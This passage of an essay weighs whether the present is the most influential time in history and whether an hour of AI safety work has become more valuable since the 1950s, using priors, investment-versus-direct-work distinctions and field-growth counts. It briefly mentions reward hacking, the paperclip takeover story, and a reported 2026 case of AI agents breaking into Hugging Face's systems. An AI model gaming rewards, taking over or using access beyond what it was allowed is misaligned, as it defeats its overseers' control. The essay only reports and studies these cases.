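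Even a low probability can justify spending now if a higher one is unlikely later. Another commenter imagined putting the chance that this decade is the hinge at one in a million, then finding evidence that raises it to 1%. If nobody expects a figure that high again for a thousand years, it may be right to drop everything and work on the problem. MacAskill agreed that this follows from the numbers, but found it hard to imagine a realistic case in which the chance was 1% for this decade and much lower for each of the next 99. His doubt seems reasonable for something like nuclear war, which could threaten people in any decade, but it is weaker for the arrival of a technology that people will invent only once.

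### Ord's declining prior

The calculation about false alarms uses the starting probability from the base-rate argument, and Ord thinks MacAskill chose the wrong starting probability. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argued that the probability should be lower for later centuries, because extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once. If the chance is the same in every century, given that it hasn't happened yet, then the chance that it happens in a particular century falls exponentially the further away that century is.

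Nobody knows the chance per century, so Ord treats it as an unknown number h between 0 and 1. Suppose that every value of h is equally likely at the start. Each century that passes without the event makes the high values less plausible, and after n such centuries the chance that it happens in the next one is

1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of h near 0 and 1 and leads to 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 on Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 on Ord's variant.

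These figures treat all centuries alike, which makes sense for some dangers but not others. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, which loosely follows an argument of Ord's, gives asteroids as an example where it does. A 100-year life has a 0.03% chance of including the biggest asteroid strike in 300,000 years of human history. But new apocalyptic weapons were obviously more likely to appear in the 20th century than in the century after 184,500 BC. Ord therefore prefers to count people rather than years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of human history. This raises the chance to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior.

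Another reader preferred to count economic growth. Growth has sped up about tenfold three or four times in human history. If it sped up that much again, output could rise by nine orders of magnitude in a century, compared with seven or eight in all of history so far.

The starting probability greatly affects what one should conclude from the same evidence. The table combines three of these starting probabilities with two assumptions about how often people at other times would see equally convincing evidence.

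| Starting probability | 1% of other times look decisive | 10% of other times look decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting people) | 84% | 34% |

So past false alarms alone don't show that the present is unlikely to be decisive. In the middle column, two people with the same record of false alarms end up at 0.1% and 84%.

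MacAskill replied that he and Ord were assigning probabilities to different claims. Ord's claim is that extinction or lock-in happens this century, while MacAskill's is that we are among the most influential people ever, which must be true of some people. He thinks Laplace's rule gives badly wrong answers for claims of the second kind. Under the rule, the first person ever to live would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of people were probably still to come.

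He also pointed out that the probabilities don't add up. Suppose you know that exactly three people will ever live. On Laplace's rule, the first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. The second has a 1/3 chance if the first isn't, and the third has a 1/4 chance if neither of the others is. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4

But one of the three must be the most influential, so their probabilities should add up to 1, as they do if each is 1/3.

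Ord answered that he would use the rule where an event at one time rules out the same event later, as with extinction, and not for superlatives in a population of known size. For an event like extinction, the missing quarter is correct, because it is the chance that all three people live and die without the event happening. The example therefore shows that Laplace's rule can't be used directly for "most influential", but it isn't evidence against using the rule to estimate the chance of extinction or lock-in.

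The two claims are still connected, and Ord used the connection against MacAskill. If humanity died out next century, it would be unsurprising if this century or the next were the most influential. So someone who starts with a tiny probability that we live at the most influential time must also think there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in next century, even after looking at the evidence. Ord found it suspicious that such a strong conclusion could follow from a choice of prior.

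Ord's own prior has an awkward consequence too. Laplace's rule, applied to centuries, implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through the first 2,000 without the event. Ord granted that this "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it ruled the prior out. It also undermines his argument that anyone unsure whose prior to use should mix the two and would end up with a substantial probability. If the two priors start with equal weight, 2,000 quiet centuries reduce the weight on Ord's to about 1 in 2,000, because his prior makes such a long quiet period very surprising and MacAskill's makes it unsurprising. When a commenter raised this, Ord accepted that it would reduce or remove the effect of mixing.

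MacAskill was sympathetic to giving earlier people more weight than later ones, but thought Ord's prior went too far. Another participant averaged over many simple patterns that influence might follow over time, and estimated a more than 50% chance that the most influential moment has already passed and a 2% chance that it falls in the next ten centuries. That 2% is about 0.2% per century, which is within the range MacAskill reached after considering the evidence.

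### Averaging over short and long futures

MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion assumes that an astronomical number of people will live. Mogensen objects that many people who call our time the hinge of history do so because they think humanity might soon die out. On MacAskill's wording, if we knew that we lived at the hinge, we would also know that humanity will survive for a very long time, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

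Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Let N be that number, counted in millions. One might think that the chance of being among the million most influential is then 1/E(N), where E(N) is the average of N over all the possible futures, weighted by how probable they are. But the Self-Sampling Assumption gives a chance of 1/n for each possible size n, and it is these chances that one has to average:

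P = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

The two results can be very far apart, because E(N) depends mostly on long futures and E(1/N) mostly on short ones. Mogensen imagines a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. N would then be 7,700, so this possibility adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to E(1/N). That is thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion. Yet if the other 90% goes to a future with a trillion trillion people, the expected number of people is still 90% of that total.

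A chance of 1 in 77,000 is still low. Raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is much less than 10 million but far more than a good clinical trial provides. Almost all of the 1 in 77,000 chance also comes from the possibility that we are the last generation. MacAskill can reply that longtermists should set that possibility aside. In a note he added to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* in March 2020, he restated the claim as both that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead.

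The trouble with that reply is that the length of the future may depend on what people do now. Suppose the present generation turns out to be the last because too few people worked on a danger they could have averted. An extra hour of that work might have done an enormous amount of expected good, even though the long future never came about. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety can't ignore such cases, because that is when the work is most needed.

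One could try to make the figure very low again by counting past people too. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that donors need to compare themselves with future people, to whom they could leave money, and that MacAskill himself believes the present is more influential than any earlier time.

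### Is it surprising to be influential, or to be early?

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, agrees that something about our apparent situation is improbable, but thinks it is how early we live. If humanity has a vast future, we are among the first 100 billion or so of an astronomical number of people. About 10% of the people who have lived so far are alive today, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion. Anyone who demands incredible evidence that this is the most influential century should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are this early.

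Shlegeris thinks this reasoning mostly gives us reason to doubt that we are early, rather than reason to save. Not being early would mean that humanity has no long future, that we live in a computer simulation, or that we are deeply confused in some other way.

He doesn't find it very surprising that we should be influential if we are early. His reasons are close to the Time of Perils view, and he adds that when there were very few humans, a volcanic eruption could have killed them all. MacAskill had already conceded a similar point to Ord, that his prior gets "washed out" by models in which it matters that we are so early and so few. People still dispute how much those features matter, and we can't settle that by counting people.

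Another of Shlegeris's objections applies only to the original wording of the 2019 post, as he later noted. MacAskill had given civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, even that small chance requires a risk of only about 0.00000009% per century. Shlegeris thought it much more sensible to start from today's risks, because we know more about them than about the distant future. If nuclear weapons alone pose a risk of 0.1% per century, and later centuries are no safer, humanity is unlikely to last more than a thousand centuries.

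He also argues that the base-rate argument counts against patient philanthropy. If money can grow for centuries, someone who invests early can do far more good than almost anyone who lives later, and base rates make it just as improbable that we have that opportunity. MacAskill's definition excludes good done by investing, so his hypothesis doesn't cover this case. But someone who rejects direct work because it would make us too special can't then recommend investing on the grounds that we are early enough to benefit from unusually long growth.

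### The trend is a separate question

Someone can reject both of these arguments and still have good reason to wait. Even if Ord is right that the chance of a decisive event this century is at least 1 in 20, an hour of AI safety work might do more good in ten years than today, because researchers will know more by then. Shlegeris takes roughly this position. He thinks the base-rate argument is deeply flawed, but suspects that the year people build the first superintelligence will be more influential than the year he was writing.

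Someone can also accept the base-rate argument and have no reason to postpone safety work. The most influential people might live thousands of years from now, while the value of an hour of safety work might fall every year from 2026 onwards because the field is becoming crowded. Waiting until 2036 would then make the work less valuable. A donor who could save for thousands of years might still want to do so for some other cause.

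Past false alarms also don't show whether influence has risen or fallen over time. Li Si may have been wrong about the next 10,000 ages, but that doesn't show whether an adviser a century earlier could have done more good or less. Influence could have risen throughout history without anyone noticing, or fallen while every generation believed it was decisive.

The base-rate argument causes one difficulty for the inductive argument. Mogensen notes that, given the Self-Sampling Assumption, the claim that we are unusually influential compared with everyone before us should start with a low probability. This is a serious problem if influence rose in a single recent jump, since we would then be among the few people who live after it. It is much less of a problem if influence has risen steadily, because every generation has then been the most influential so far, and ours is not unusual.

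## Whether the trend depends on how influence is defined

Mogensen's main objection to the inductive argument is that MacAskill hasn't settled what "influential" means, so influence may rise under one definition but not another. He also thinks the evidence for a trend is weaker than it looks, though he doesn't dispute that people know more than they did in 1600.

### One step or a steady climb

Mogensen objects that MacAskill rarely compares past dates with each other. Even if we are more influential than people were in 1600, 1920 and 1970, those three dates could be ranked by influence in six ways, and influence rises steadily in only one of them.

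MacAskill offers some evidence about how past dates rank in influence. His reason for thinking it less clear-cut that today is more influential than 1920 or 1970 is also a reason to rank those two dates above 1600. He also compares two past dates directly when he considers helping one's contemporaries, which became easier between the 1920s and the 1970s as cheap life-saving medicine arrived. So influence probably rose in at least two steps, though none of this shows that someone trying to shape the distant future had more influence in 1970 than in 1920.

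Influence may also have peaked and fallen before now. When Mogensen's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, one reader made a case for about 1780 as the most influential time. There were far fewer people then, and they could have guessed from the spread of religion how much printing, industry and new political ideas would matter. The reader still leaned towards the present. But a peak around 1780 would mean that influence goes up and down, so a recent rise would be weaker evidence of another rise.

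For someone deciding whether to postpone AI safety work by ten years, the order of the earlier dates matters less than whether the causes of the latest rise can recur. For example, safety researchers can find out only once that deep learning works. A steady flow of smaller findings would be better evidence that the next few years will bring more.

### Why coming first doesn't guarantee influence

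Mogensen finds it surprising that influence should rise over time, since causes only work forwards. People in 1600 affected everything that people in 1920 owned, knew and wanted, but not the reverse. He thinks a rise is possible only because MacAskill's definition of influence leaves out the good people do by investing. Whatever people in 1600 achieved through the opportunities, abilities and goals of later generations can then count as a return on investment and be excluded.

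In a footnote, MacAskill addresses the related point that later people have fewer future lives to affect. He argues that this makes little difference, because the first person ever to live has only about twice as many lives ahead as the median person. His argument covers how many people come afterwards, but not how much control earlier people have over them.

Counting only the effects that people could have foreseen resolves part of the puzzle. A person who held up a cart in 1600 probably changed who was born in later centuries, but had no reason to expect the change to be for the better, so that effect adds nothing to the expected good of the act. The foreseeable effects, such as those of leaving money or founding a school, are often the hardest to sort into direct work and investment, so Mogensen is right that much of the argument depends on that distinction.

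### What people could have done and what they would have done

The inductive argument depends on ignorance having made past people less influential. But MacAskill says that the probabilities in his definition are our own, and Mogensen points out that it is then unclear why past people's ignorance should matter. Suppose someone in 1600 could have spent a sum in three ways, which we estimate would have done 10, 2 and −1 units of good. The most good this person could have done is 10 units, even if they didn't know which option was best.

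Mistaken moral views raise the same difficulty, because they make people less likely to choose the best option without removing it. MacAskill measures influence by what people can do, so it is hard to see why he gives moral progress the most weight.

Mogensen considers a repair for both problems. Imagine that people at time *t* had tried to do the most good. Use their own factual and moral beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and call that choice a(t). Then use our beliefs to estimate the result:

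influence at t = E_now[good done by a(t)]

If the person in 1600 would have chosen the option worth 2, their influence is 2, not 10. If their moral views would have led them to choose the harmful option, their influence is −1.

The repair gives the right results for MacAskill's examples. The person who could have dissuaded Hitler still counts as highly influential, because we imagine them trying. The unknowing hunter-gatherer doesn't count as highly influential, because trying wouldn't have helped. The repair also fits his example of a future person with an 80% chance of deciding well, since the 80% is our estimate of how good that person's choice would be.

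*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* defines influence in much the same way, by which person we would rather give a unit of resources to, but it requires the recipient to be a longtermist altruist. If the person in 1600 already shares our concern for the distant future, we remove some of the moral progress that was supposed to explain the rise in influence. Better factual knowledge then has to explain most of what remains.

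Influence covers only direct work, but someone in 1600 who wanted to do the most good might have decided to invest instead. So we have to imagine that they wanted to do the most good by direct spending in particular. Mogensen calls this a somewhat unnatural goal, though he doesn't think it makes the repair fail. The goal is quite ordinary in AI safety. For example, a researcher whose grant pays only for research, not teaching or fundraising, has to find the best direct use of the money.

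### The line between direct work and investment

The repair works only if we can tell direct work from investment, and Mogensen thinks the argument's deepest problems lie in drawing that distinction. In his 2022 chapter, MacAskill counts both saving money and spending time recruiting impartial altruists as investment. But the chapter seems to treat his possible exception for 1600, shaping the values of the time, as direct work, whereas the 2019 post treats spreading values as a way of investing.

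Mogensen sees no strict contradiction within the chapter, since one can persuade people that courts should stop using torture without turning anyone into an impartial altruist. But he can't see why anyone would want to distinguish the two. He also asks how to classify spending money, rather than time, on recruiting altruists, and making existing altruists more powerful without increasing their number. Both seem to belong with recruitment, but MacAskill gives no principle for deciding what else does.

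Longtermists can't distinguish investment from direct work by whether the intended benefit is distant or immediate, because everything they do for the far future would then count as investment. They would have no direct work to compare across the centuries, and it would be true by definition that they should put investment first. MacAskill treats whether they should as an open question that depends on how influential the present is.

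A more promising principle is based on how the benefit comes about rather than when. Work counts as investment to the extent that its value depends on what later altruists do with the money, skills or people it provides. Setting up a fund is investment because the fund does no good until somebody spends it. Deflecting an asteroid is not, because humanity survives without later altruists having to build on the work.

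This principle doesn't give a sharp line either. Cotton-Barratt argues in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020) that most of what longtermists call spending is really investment. It pays for research, careers, books and community-building in the hope of bringing in more people and money later. He guessed that by 2070 only a small share of the movement's resources would come from financial investments made since 2020. In the comments he added that almost all longtermist projects rely on other people's actions for their effect. His example of nearly pure spending, which he called slightly cartoonish, was giving money to the leading AI company to increase its lead, in the belief that a less competitive race would be safer.

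### Cases from AI safety

The table applies three possible tests to seven kinds of work. The first is the definition in MacAskill's chapter, taken literally. The second is whether the work increases what people can do for AI safety later. The third, stricter test comes from Max Daniel, who suggested in reply to Cotton-Barratt that something is fully an investment only if its proceeds could move to another cause.

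| Work done now | Saves money or adds altruists? | Helps later safety work? | Could the proceeds change cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing a textbook | Only if it wins people over | Yes | Mostly not |
| Training a student | Only if the student becomes an altruist | Yes | If the student would switch |
| Founding an institute | Partly, if it recruits altruists | Yes, besides its current research | If its staff and funders would switch |
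| Building a research tool | No | Yes, besides its current use | If it is useful elsewhere |
| Publishing a list of open problems | Only if it wins people over | Yes | Mostly not |
| Testing a model just before release | No | A little, through what the testers learn | Mostly not |

Training a student is an investment in the ordinary sense, but it fails the literal test if the student is already an altruist or never becomes one. It also fails Daniel's test if the student would refuse to switch to another cause, such as climate change, that turned out to matter more. A donor choosing among all causes should care about this, but someone committed to AI safety needs to know only whether the student will still be useful there in five or ten years.

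The student's next steps matter too. In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Trammell warned that recruits may be passionate about a cause and spend everything on it the next year. Such recruits can delay work by only a year. He also pointed out that recruitment draws people away from other things they would have done, and those who are easiest to recruit may have been about to do similar work anyway.

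The list of open problems is the hardest to classify. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours observed that papers on a new topic can look like attempts to solve a problem and also draw more researchers into the area. He cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as a paper that did this well, but he thought most research brings in fewer people than work designed to recruit them.

Todd suggested sorting activities by their aims. Cotton-Barratt replied that the same activity could then fall into different categories depending on who funded it. If Alice pays for a doctorate out of her savings to build her career, that is investment, but it isn't obvious how to classify a scholarship that someone gives her for the same reason. He preferred to give every activity two scores, one for the resources it brings in and one for its progress on the problem itself, and Todd agreed.

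Scoring both effects lets us compare activities without classifying them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could spend 100 hours writing a list of open problems. The list would directly do as much good as 20 hours of ordinary research today, and it would lead others to do 300 extra hours of research in five years. If an hour of research will then be worth half as much as now, the list is worth 20 + 150 = 170 of today's hours, more than the 100 it takes, so the researcher should write it. If the value of an hour will instead fall to a fifth, the list is worth only 20 + 60 = 80, and the researcher should do ordinary research.

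Whether influence has risen still depends on whether field-building counts as direct work or as investment. Suppose that when a field is new, an hour of research is worth 1 and an hour of field-building is worth 10. Ten years later, research is worth 3 an hour and field-building 2. If field-building counts as investment, the best direct work has gone from 1 to 3, and influence has tripled. If it counts as direct work, the best has gone from 10 to 3, and influence has fallen by 70%. Field-building usually achieves more in a young field than in an established one, so leaving it out will tend to make influence appear to rise.

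### Comparing the two at the same time

Even with a clear line, Mogensen thinks MacAskill may be comparing the wrong things. One time could be more influential than another because direct work does more good, or because it has a bigger advantage over investment. If direct work and investment have risen in step, as in the case he imagines, influence has risen only in the first sense. Mogensen thinks MacAskill's evidence is about how much good direct work does, but a donor deciding whether to save needs to know how much better it is than investing.

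But the two values can't move independently, because saved money does good only when someone spends it. Suppose each dollar saved turns into *g* dollars on average, after investment returns and the risk of losing everything. Leaving aside diminishing returns, saving is then worth *g* times the later value of direct work. If that value is rising, saving is better than spending today unless *g* is far enough below 1 to cancel the rise. For example, if direct work becomes 3% more valuable each year and investments earn 5%, the two options are equal only if savers have about a 7.5% chance each year of losing everything. If the chance is lower, the rising trend favours saving.

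A 7.5% risk may be realistic for money left by someone in 1600, which had to survive centuries of war and confiscation. It is high for a donor who saves for ten years, unless we include the chance that AI ends the opportunity before the money is spent. For a teacher, *g* is the number of hours of later safety work that an hour of teaching produces, and it could easily be above 1.

### The versions that survive

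Mogensen concludes that MacAskill fails to make a convincing case against the hinge of history hypothesis, but doesn't conclude that the hypothesis is true. He adds that the writers MacAskill criticises are even less clear about what they mean by an important time, and that the debate first needs clearer concepts.

MacAskill doesn't seem to have published a reply, and neither of the two readers who commented on the Forum in 2023 discussed the distinction between direct work and investment. In the main later work on the concept itself, *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (2025), Roussos, Adler and colleagues assess six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists, and add one of their own based on decision theory. They want a definition to put human agency at the centre, to bear on decisions and to have implications for the use of resources. None of the seven fully meets all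 three criteria, so they recommend thinking about specific risks and decisions without the idea of a hinge.

The inductive argument can do without that idea too, but not every version of it survives. If influence is the most good that people could have done by our lights, growing knowledge no longer explains why it should rise. If it includes good done by investing, earlier people have a built-in advantage and the trend may run the other way. The version that survives uses Mogensen's repair and makes the step from direct work to investment explicit. For AI safety it needs three premises:

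1. If safety workers had always put an extra hour into the direct work they thought best, that hour would, by our estimate, have done more good in later years than in earlier ones.
2. The causes of this rise will continue, and nothing else will outweigh them.
3. Enough of what people invest now will reach those later years as useful work.

Anyone testing the first premise against the field's history should decide beforehand whether founding AI safety counts as direct work, because that choice alone can change the trend in influence from rising to falling.

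## Whether AI safety work has become more valuable per hour since the 1950s

The first people to work on AI safety founded the field while doing their research. If that counts as direct work, some of their hours probably did far more good than an hour does today. The comparison is closer if only the research counts, because they knew little about the systems they were trying to make safe, although hardly anyone else was working on the problem.

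### Shulman's case for 1960

Shulman made the main case for early work in his comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He argued that altruists could have acted on the warnings of Turing, Good and others when they were made. Scientists were reasonably unsure how long human-level AI would take, so it made sense to prepare in case it came early. People could also have developed much more of the theory of alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

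Some of the mathematics already existed. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published a theory of rational choice in the 1940s. In 1957 Richard Bellman published methods that still underlie reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Someone in 1960 could have asked what such a program would do if its reward didn't quite match what its designers wanted.

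Shulman's strongest reason for favouring early work was that crowding makes founding a field worth far more per person than enlarging it later. He compared founders of a field to founders of companies, who can earn very large returns because they see an opportunity that other investors don't yet recognise. Those unusual returns disappear once everyone agrees that the investment is good. He therefore found it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than 2019 for one more altruist to reduce existential risk, even judged without hindsight.

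That claim covers every existential risk, so it doesn't show that an hour of AI safety work in particular was worth more in 1960. The altruist Shulman imagined could also have worked on nuclear weapons, or on biological weapons, where he thought arms control could have achieved much more than it did. Those dangers were already present, whereas work on AI in 1960 would have had to stay useful for some sixty years before there were any systems to apply it to.

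MacAskill withdrew his claim that people before about 1990 were unaware of risks from AI. He still thought that in the 1950s he might have picked the wrong danger, as some futurists later did with nanotechnology. Another commenter guessed that an altruistic movement at the time would have spread its efforts widely, studying nuclear winter and radioactive "dirty bombs" earlier than scientists did and worrying about a totalitarian state that could never be overthrown.

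MacAskill also questioned whether returns diminish from the first hour. Most projects have fixed costs and become more efficient as they grow, so he expected an S-shaped curve, with returns that rise at first and fall later. A field's first workers may therefore achieve less per hour than those who join once it has journals, supervisors and funders. His other answer, that new fields will keep appearing, applies within AI safety only if new lines of research open up.

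### Whom to imagine in 1960

Nobody in 1960 belonged to a community devoted to protecting the distant future, so the actual returns on that community's work were zero, as Shulman pointed out. To estimate what an hour of safety work would have been worth then, we have to imagine someone doing it, and the estimate depends on whom we imagine.

A typical computer scientist in 1960 might not have understood a request to spend an hour on AI safety. Someone who cared about the problem as much as today's safety researchers do, but had only the knowledge of the time, might have written a far-sighted essay. If we also tell this person that AI will one day learn from huge amounts of text, we give them some of the knowledge that is supposed to make us more influential than they were.

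MacAskill wanted a thought experiment as close as possible to our real choice of how much to spend now and how much to pass on to future altruists. He thought that imagining a longtermist in the past made his argument harder to win, since he would be even less willing to give resources to a past person who might not care about the long-run future.

For AI safety, the fairest choice seems to be someone who has already decided to work on the problem but has only the knowledge and tools of their time. This fits the definition of influence that MacAskill uses, which depends on what a person could know. It also favours 1960, because it rules out the person working on nanotechnology instead. They can still make a similar mistake by preparing for the wrong kind of AI.

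The estimate also depends on whether we imagine this person working alone. A lone researcher in 1960 would have had no colleagues to find mistakes and no students to continue the work. An extra hour would probably have achieved more if ten other researchers had been working on the problem, but that assumes a small field already existed. Shulman and MacAskill may disagree partly because they are imagining researchers in different situations.

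### From Turing to deep learning

In the 1950s and 1960s, a few scientists stated the basic worries. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers gave it rather than the one they really wanted. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so it was important to keep the first one under control.

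All of these ideas are still part of the case for AI safety. But none came with a method, and there were few systems to test one on. One of the most impressive learning programs of the time, by Arthur Samuel, played draughts. Nobody seems to have worked on the problem full time or had a grant for it.

The history of other technologies suggests that there may have been little useful work to do in these years, even though few people were doing it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) considers electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel. He finds it very difficult to imagine what individuals could have done early in the development of any of them to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman who wanted industrialisation to go well in 1780 would have found almost nobody else working on the problem, but it isn't clear that he could have achieved much.

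A member of Garfinkel's audience objected that AI is different because it is a machine for solving problems. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought it fairly plausible that, over a very long time, people would gradually hand over responsibility to machines until they couldn't take it back. But he doubted that anyone working on the problem today could do much about it if the handover takes a thousand years. For someone in 1960, the decisive period was only decades away, but that was still long enough for most detailed plans to become useless.

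The first organisation in the field was the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which started in 2000. It originally aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and turned to the dangers only later. This supports MacAskill's view that past altruists could easily go wrong, since even people who thought unusually hard about AI began by pushing in a direction they came to regret. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005. A handful of people worked on AI risk at the two institutes, with money from a few donors.

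Earlier AI safety researchers could test almost nothing, because AI systems could do only narrow tasks, so they relied on thought experiments. In the best-known one, a factory owner tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. Garfinkel points out that in such stories a system usually becomes extremely capable before it receives a goal. Machine learning is closer to the reverse, because researchers choose a goal or a form of feedback first and the system becomes more capable as it trains. Another theme of the stories is that human preferences are too subtle to write down, but machine learning systems can already do things nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces. Garfinkel, who isn't a technical researcher, said that some technical researchers had similar doubts.

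Few people in the field now work on the theory that grew out of this period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute specialised in agent foundations, the abstract study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) draws on a list of organisations with some 620 full-time technical workers, about 8 of them in groups devoted to agent foundations. The institute's own technical programme ended in 2024. This is evidence that an hour of work on the theory produced less for later researchers to build on than its developers hoped. It doesn't prove that the theory was wrong, since fashion and funding also affect what people study.

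The early writing had more effect through the people it persuaded. Garfinkel met technical researchers who had first worried about one system suddenly leaping ahead of all others. They still worried about catastrophic accidents, but their arguments no longer required such a leap. He warned that when a community keeps changing its reasons for the same conclusion, its members may be defending something they already want to believe. If the new reasons are good, the early essays were valuable for recruiting people even if their arguments failed.

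Between 2014 and 2016 the field gained a wider audience and systems to experiment on. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, when deep learning was already producing systems that could recognise images and play video games. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then described the dangers as faults that researchers could study in such systems. One was "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. Garfinkel thought that AI researchers could recognise their own concerns more easily when the dangers were described this way. The field still uses "reward hacking" and several of the paper's other terms.

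Funding also grew. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, and in 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, gave about $5.5 million to start a centre for AI safety at Berkeley.

### From fewer than 100 workers to more than 1,000

In 2018, Garfinkel estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide, depending on how one counts, were working on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. About 5% of the Open Philanthropy Project's grants went toward work on risks from AI.

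The field's most widely used result dates from about this time. In 2017, six researchers, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained systems to pursue goals that nobody had written down, by asking people which of two short clips showed the better behaviour. Companies later used a version of the method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT. Critics object that it did as much to speed up the industry, by making AI products more useful, as it did to make those products safe. Even so, it shows that a small group could achieve a lot once it had suitable systems to work with.

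The field grew quickly after that. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety and 100 on governance and other non-technical work. The 2025 analysis estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. Growth was slow until around 2020, and about three quarters of the technical workers on its list are at organisations founded in 2021 or later.

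Some of the apparent growth probably comes from a broader count. The 2025 analysis puts growth in non-technical work at about 30% a year. At that rate, 100 workers in 2022 would have become about 220 by 2025, less than half of the 500 it reports. Readers also pointed out that the analysis omits many academics and Chinese groups, and includes people at some institutes who mostly work on other subjects.

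Another recent count shows how much the total depends on the definition of safety work. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026), the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. It attributed 119 to Anthropic, where the 2025 analysis had counted 40 technical workers. Glass.ai included people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, and some on temporary fellowships. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the figure was too low, and xAI didn't reply. Estimates of the field's size could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a roughly tenfold rise since 2018 is hard to explain by differences in counting alone.

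Funding has grown as well, though a reliable total is hard to find. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), more than three times what Musk gave for the whole field in 2015. Stan says the next wave of money will come once AI companies list their shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Promised resources don't always reach researchers. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety research team, which it dissolved within a year.

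Researchers in this latest period can study the kind of failure that earlier ones could only imagine. Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. An article in Mint notes that nuclear energy, aviation and pharmaceuticals built up their safety rules over decades, often after catastrophic failures. If AI is similar, researchers may learn much more from an hour examining a real failure than from an hour guessing what failures will look like.

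### How much crowding could cost

Suppose, for illustration, that progress in AI safety grows with the logarithm of all the work done so far:

progress = k × ln(W)

Suppose progress in AI safety grows with the logarithm of the total researcher-years spent on it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then produces as much progress as going from 100 to 1,000, and the progress from an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total so far. An hour of work after 5,000 researcher-years therefore adds 1/500 of what an hour added after 10. For the later hour to do as much good, better knowledge has to make it 500 times as effective.

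These totals are roughly realistic. If the number of workers grew steadily between counts, they did about 900 researcher-years of work from 2018 to 2022 and 2,100 from 2022 to 2025. Adding a few hundred for everything before 2018 and one more year at the 2025 level gives a little over 4,000. The true figure may be higher because the counts leave some people out. The total probably passed 10 researcher-years in the early 2000s.

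Logarithmic returns are a harsh assumption, so the table also shows the result if four times the work produces twice the progress, as with η = 0.5 in the earlier examples. In that case, the required improvement is the square root of the ratio between the two totals.

| Starting point | Total work by then | Improvement needed by 5,000 researcher-years, logarithm | Improvement needed, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
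| Early 2000s | 10 | 500 times | 22 times |
| 2018 | 300 | 17 times | 4 times |
| 2022 | 1,200 | 4 times | 2 times |

Nobody has measured how much more effective an hour of safety research has become. A 22-fold improvement since the early 2000s seems quite possible, because researchers then had no relevant systems to study and much of their theory has had little use. A 500-fold improvement is harder to believe. The improvement required since 2018 is smaller, but so is the gain in knowledge, because researchers in 2018 already had deep learning and the 2016 list of problems.

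The table treats AI safety as a single problem, which overstates the crowding. If new knowledge had opened 100 equally valuable lines of research, and researchers had divided the 5,000 years evenly among them, each line would have had 50 years of work. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra hour would then add a fifth of what it added when the field had one line and 10 years of work, so it would need to be only 5 times as effective to break even. Much of today's research is on topics that hardly existed in 2000, such as testing language models for dangerous abilities. But 100 equally valuable lines is a generous assumption, because researchers tend to start with the lines that look most promising.

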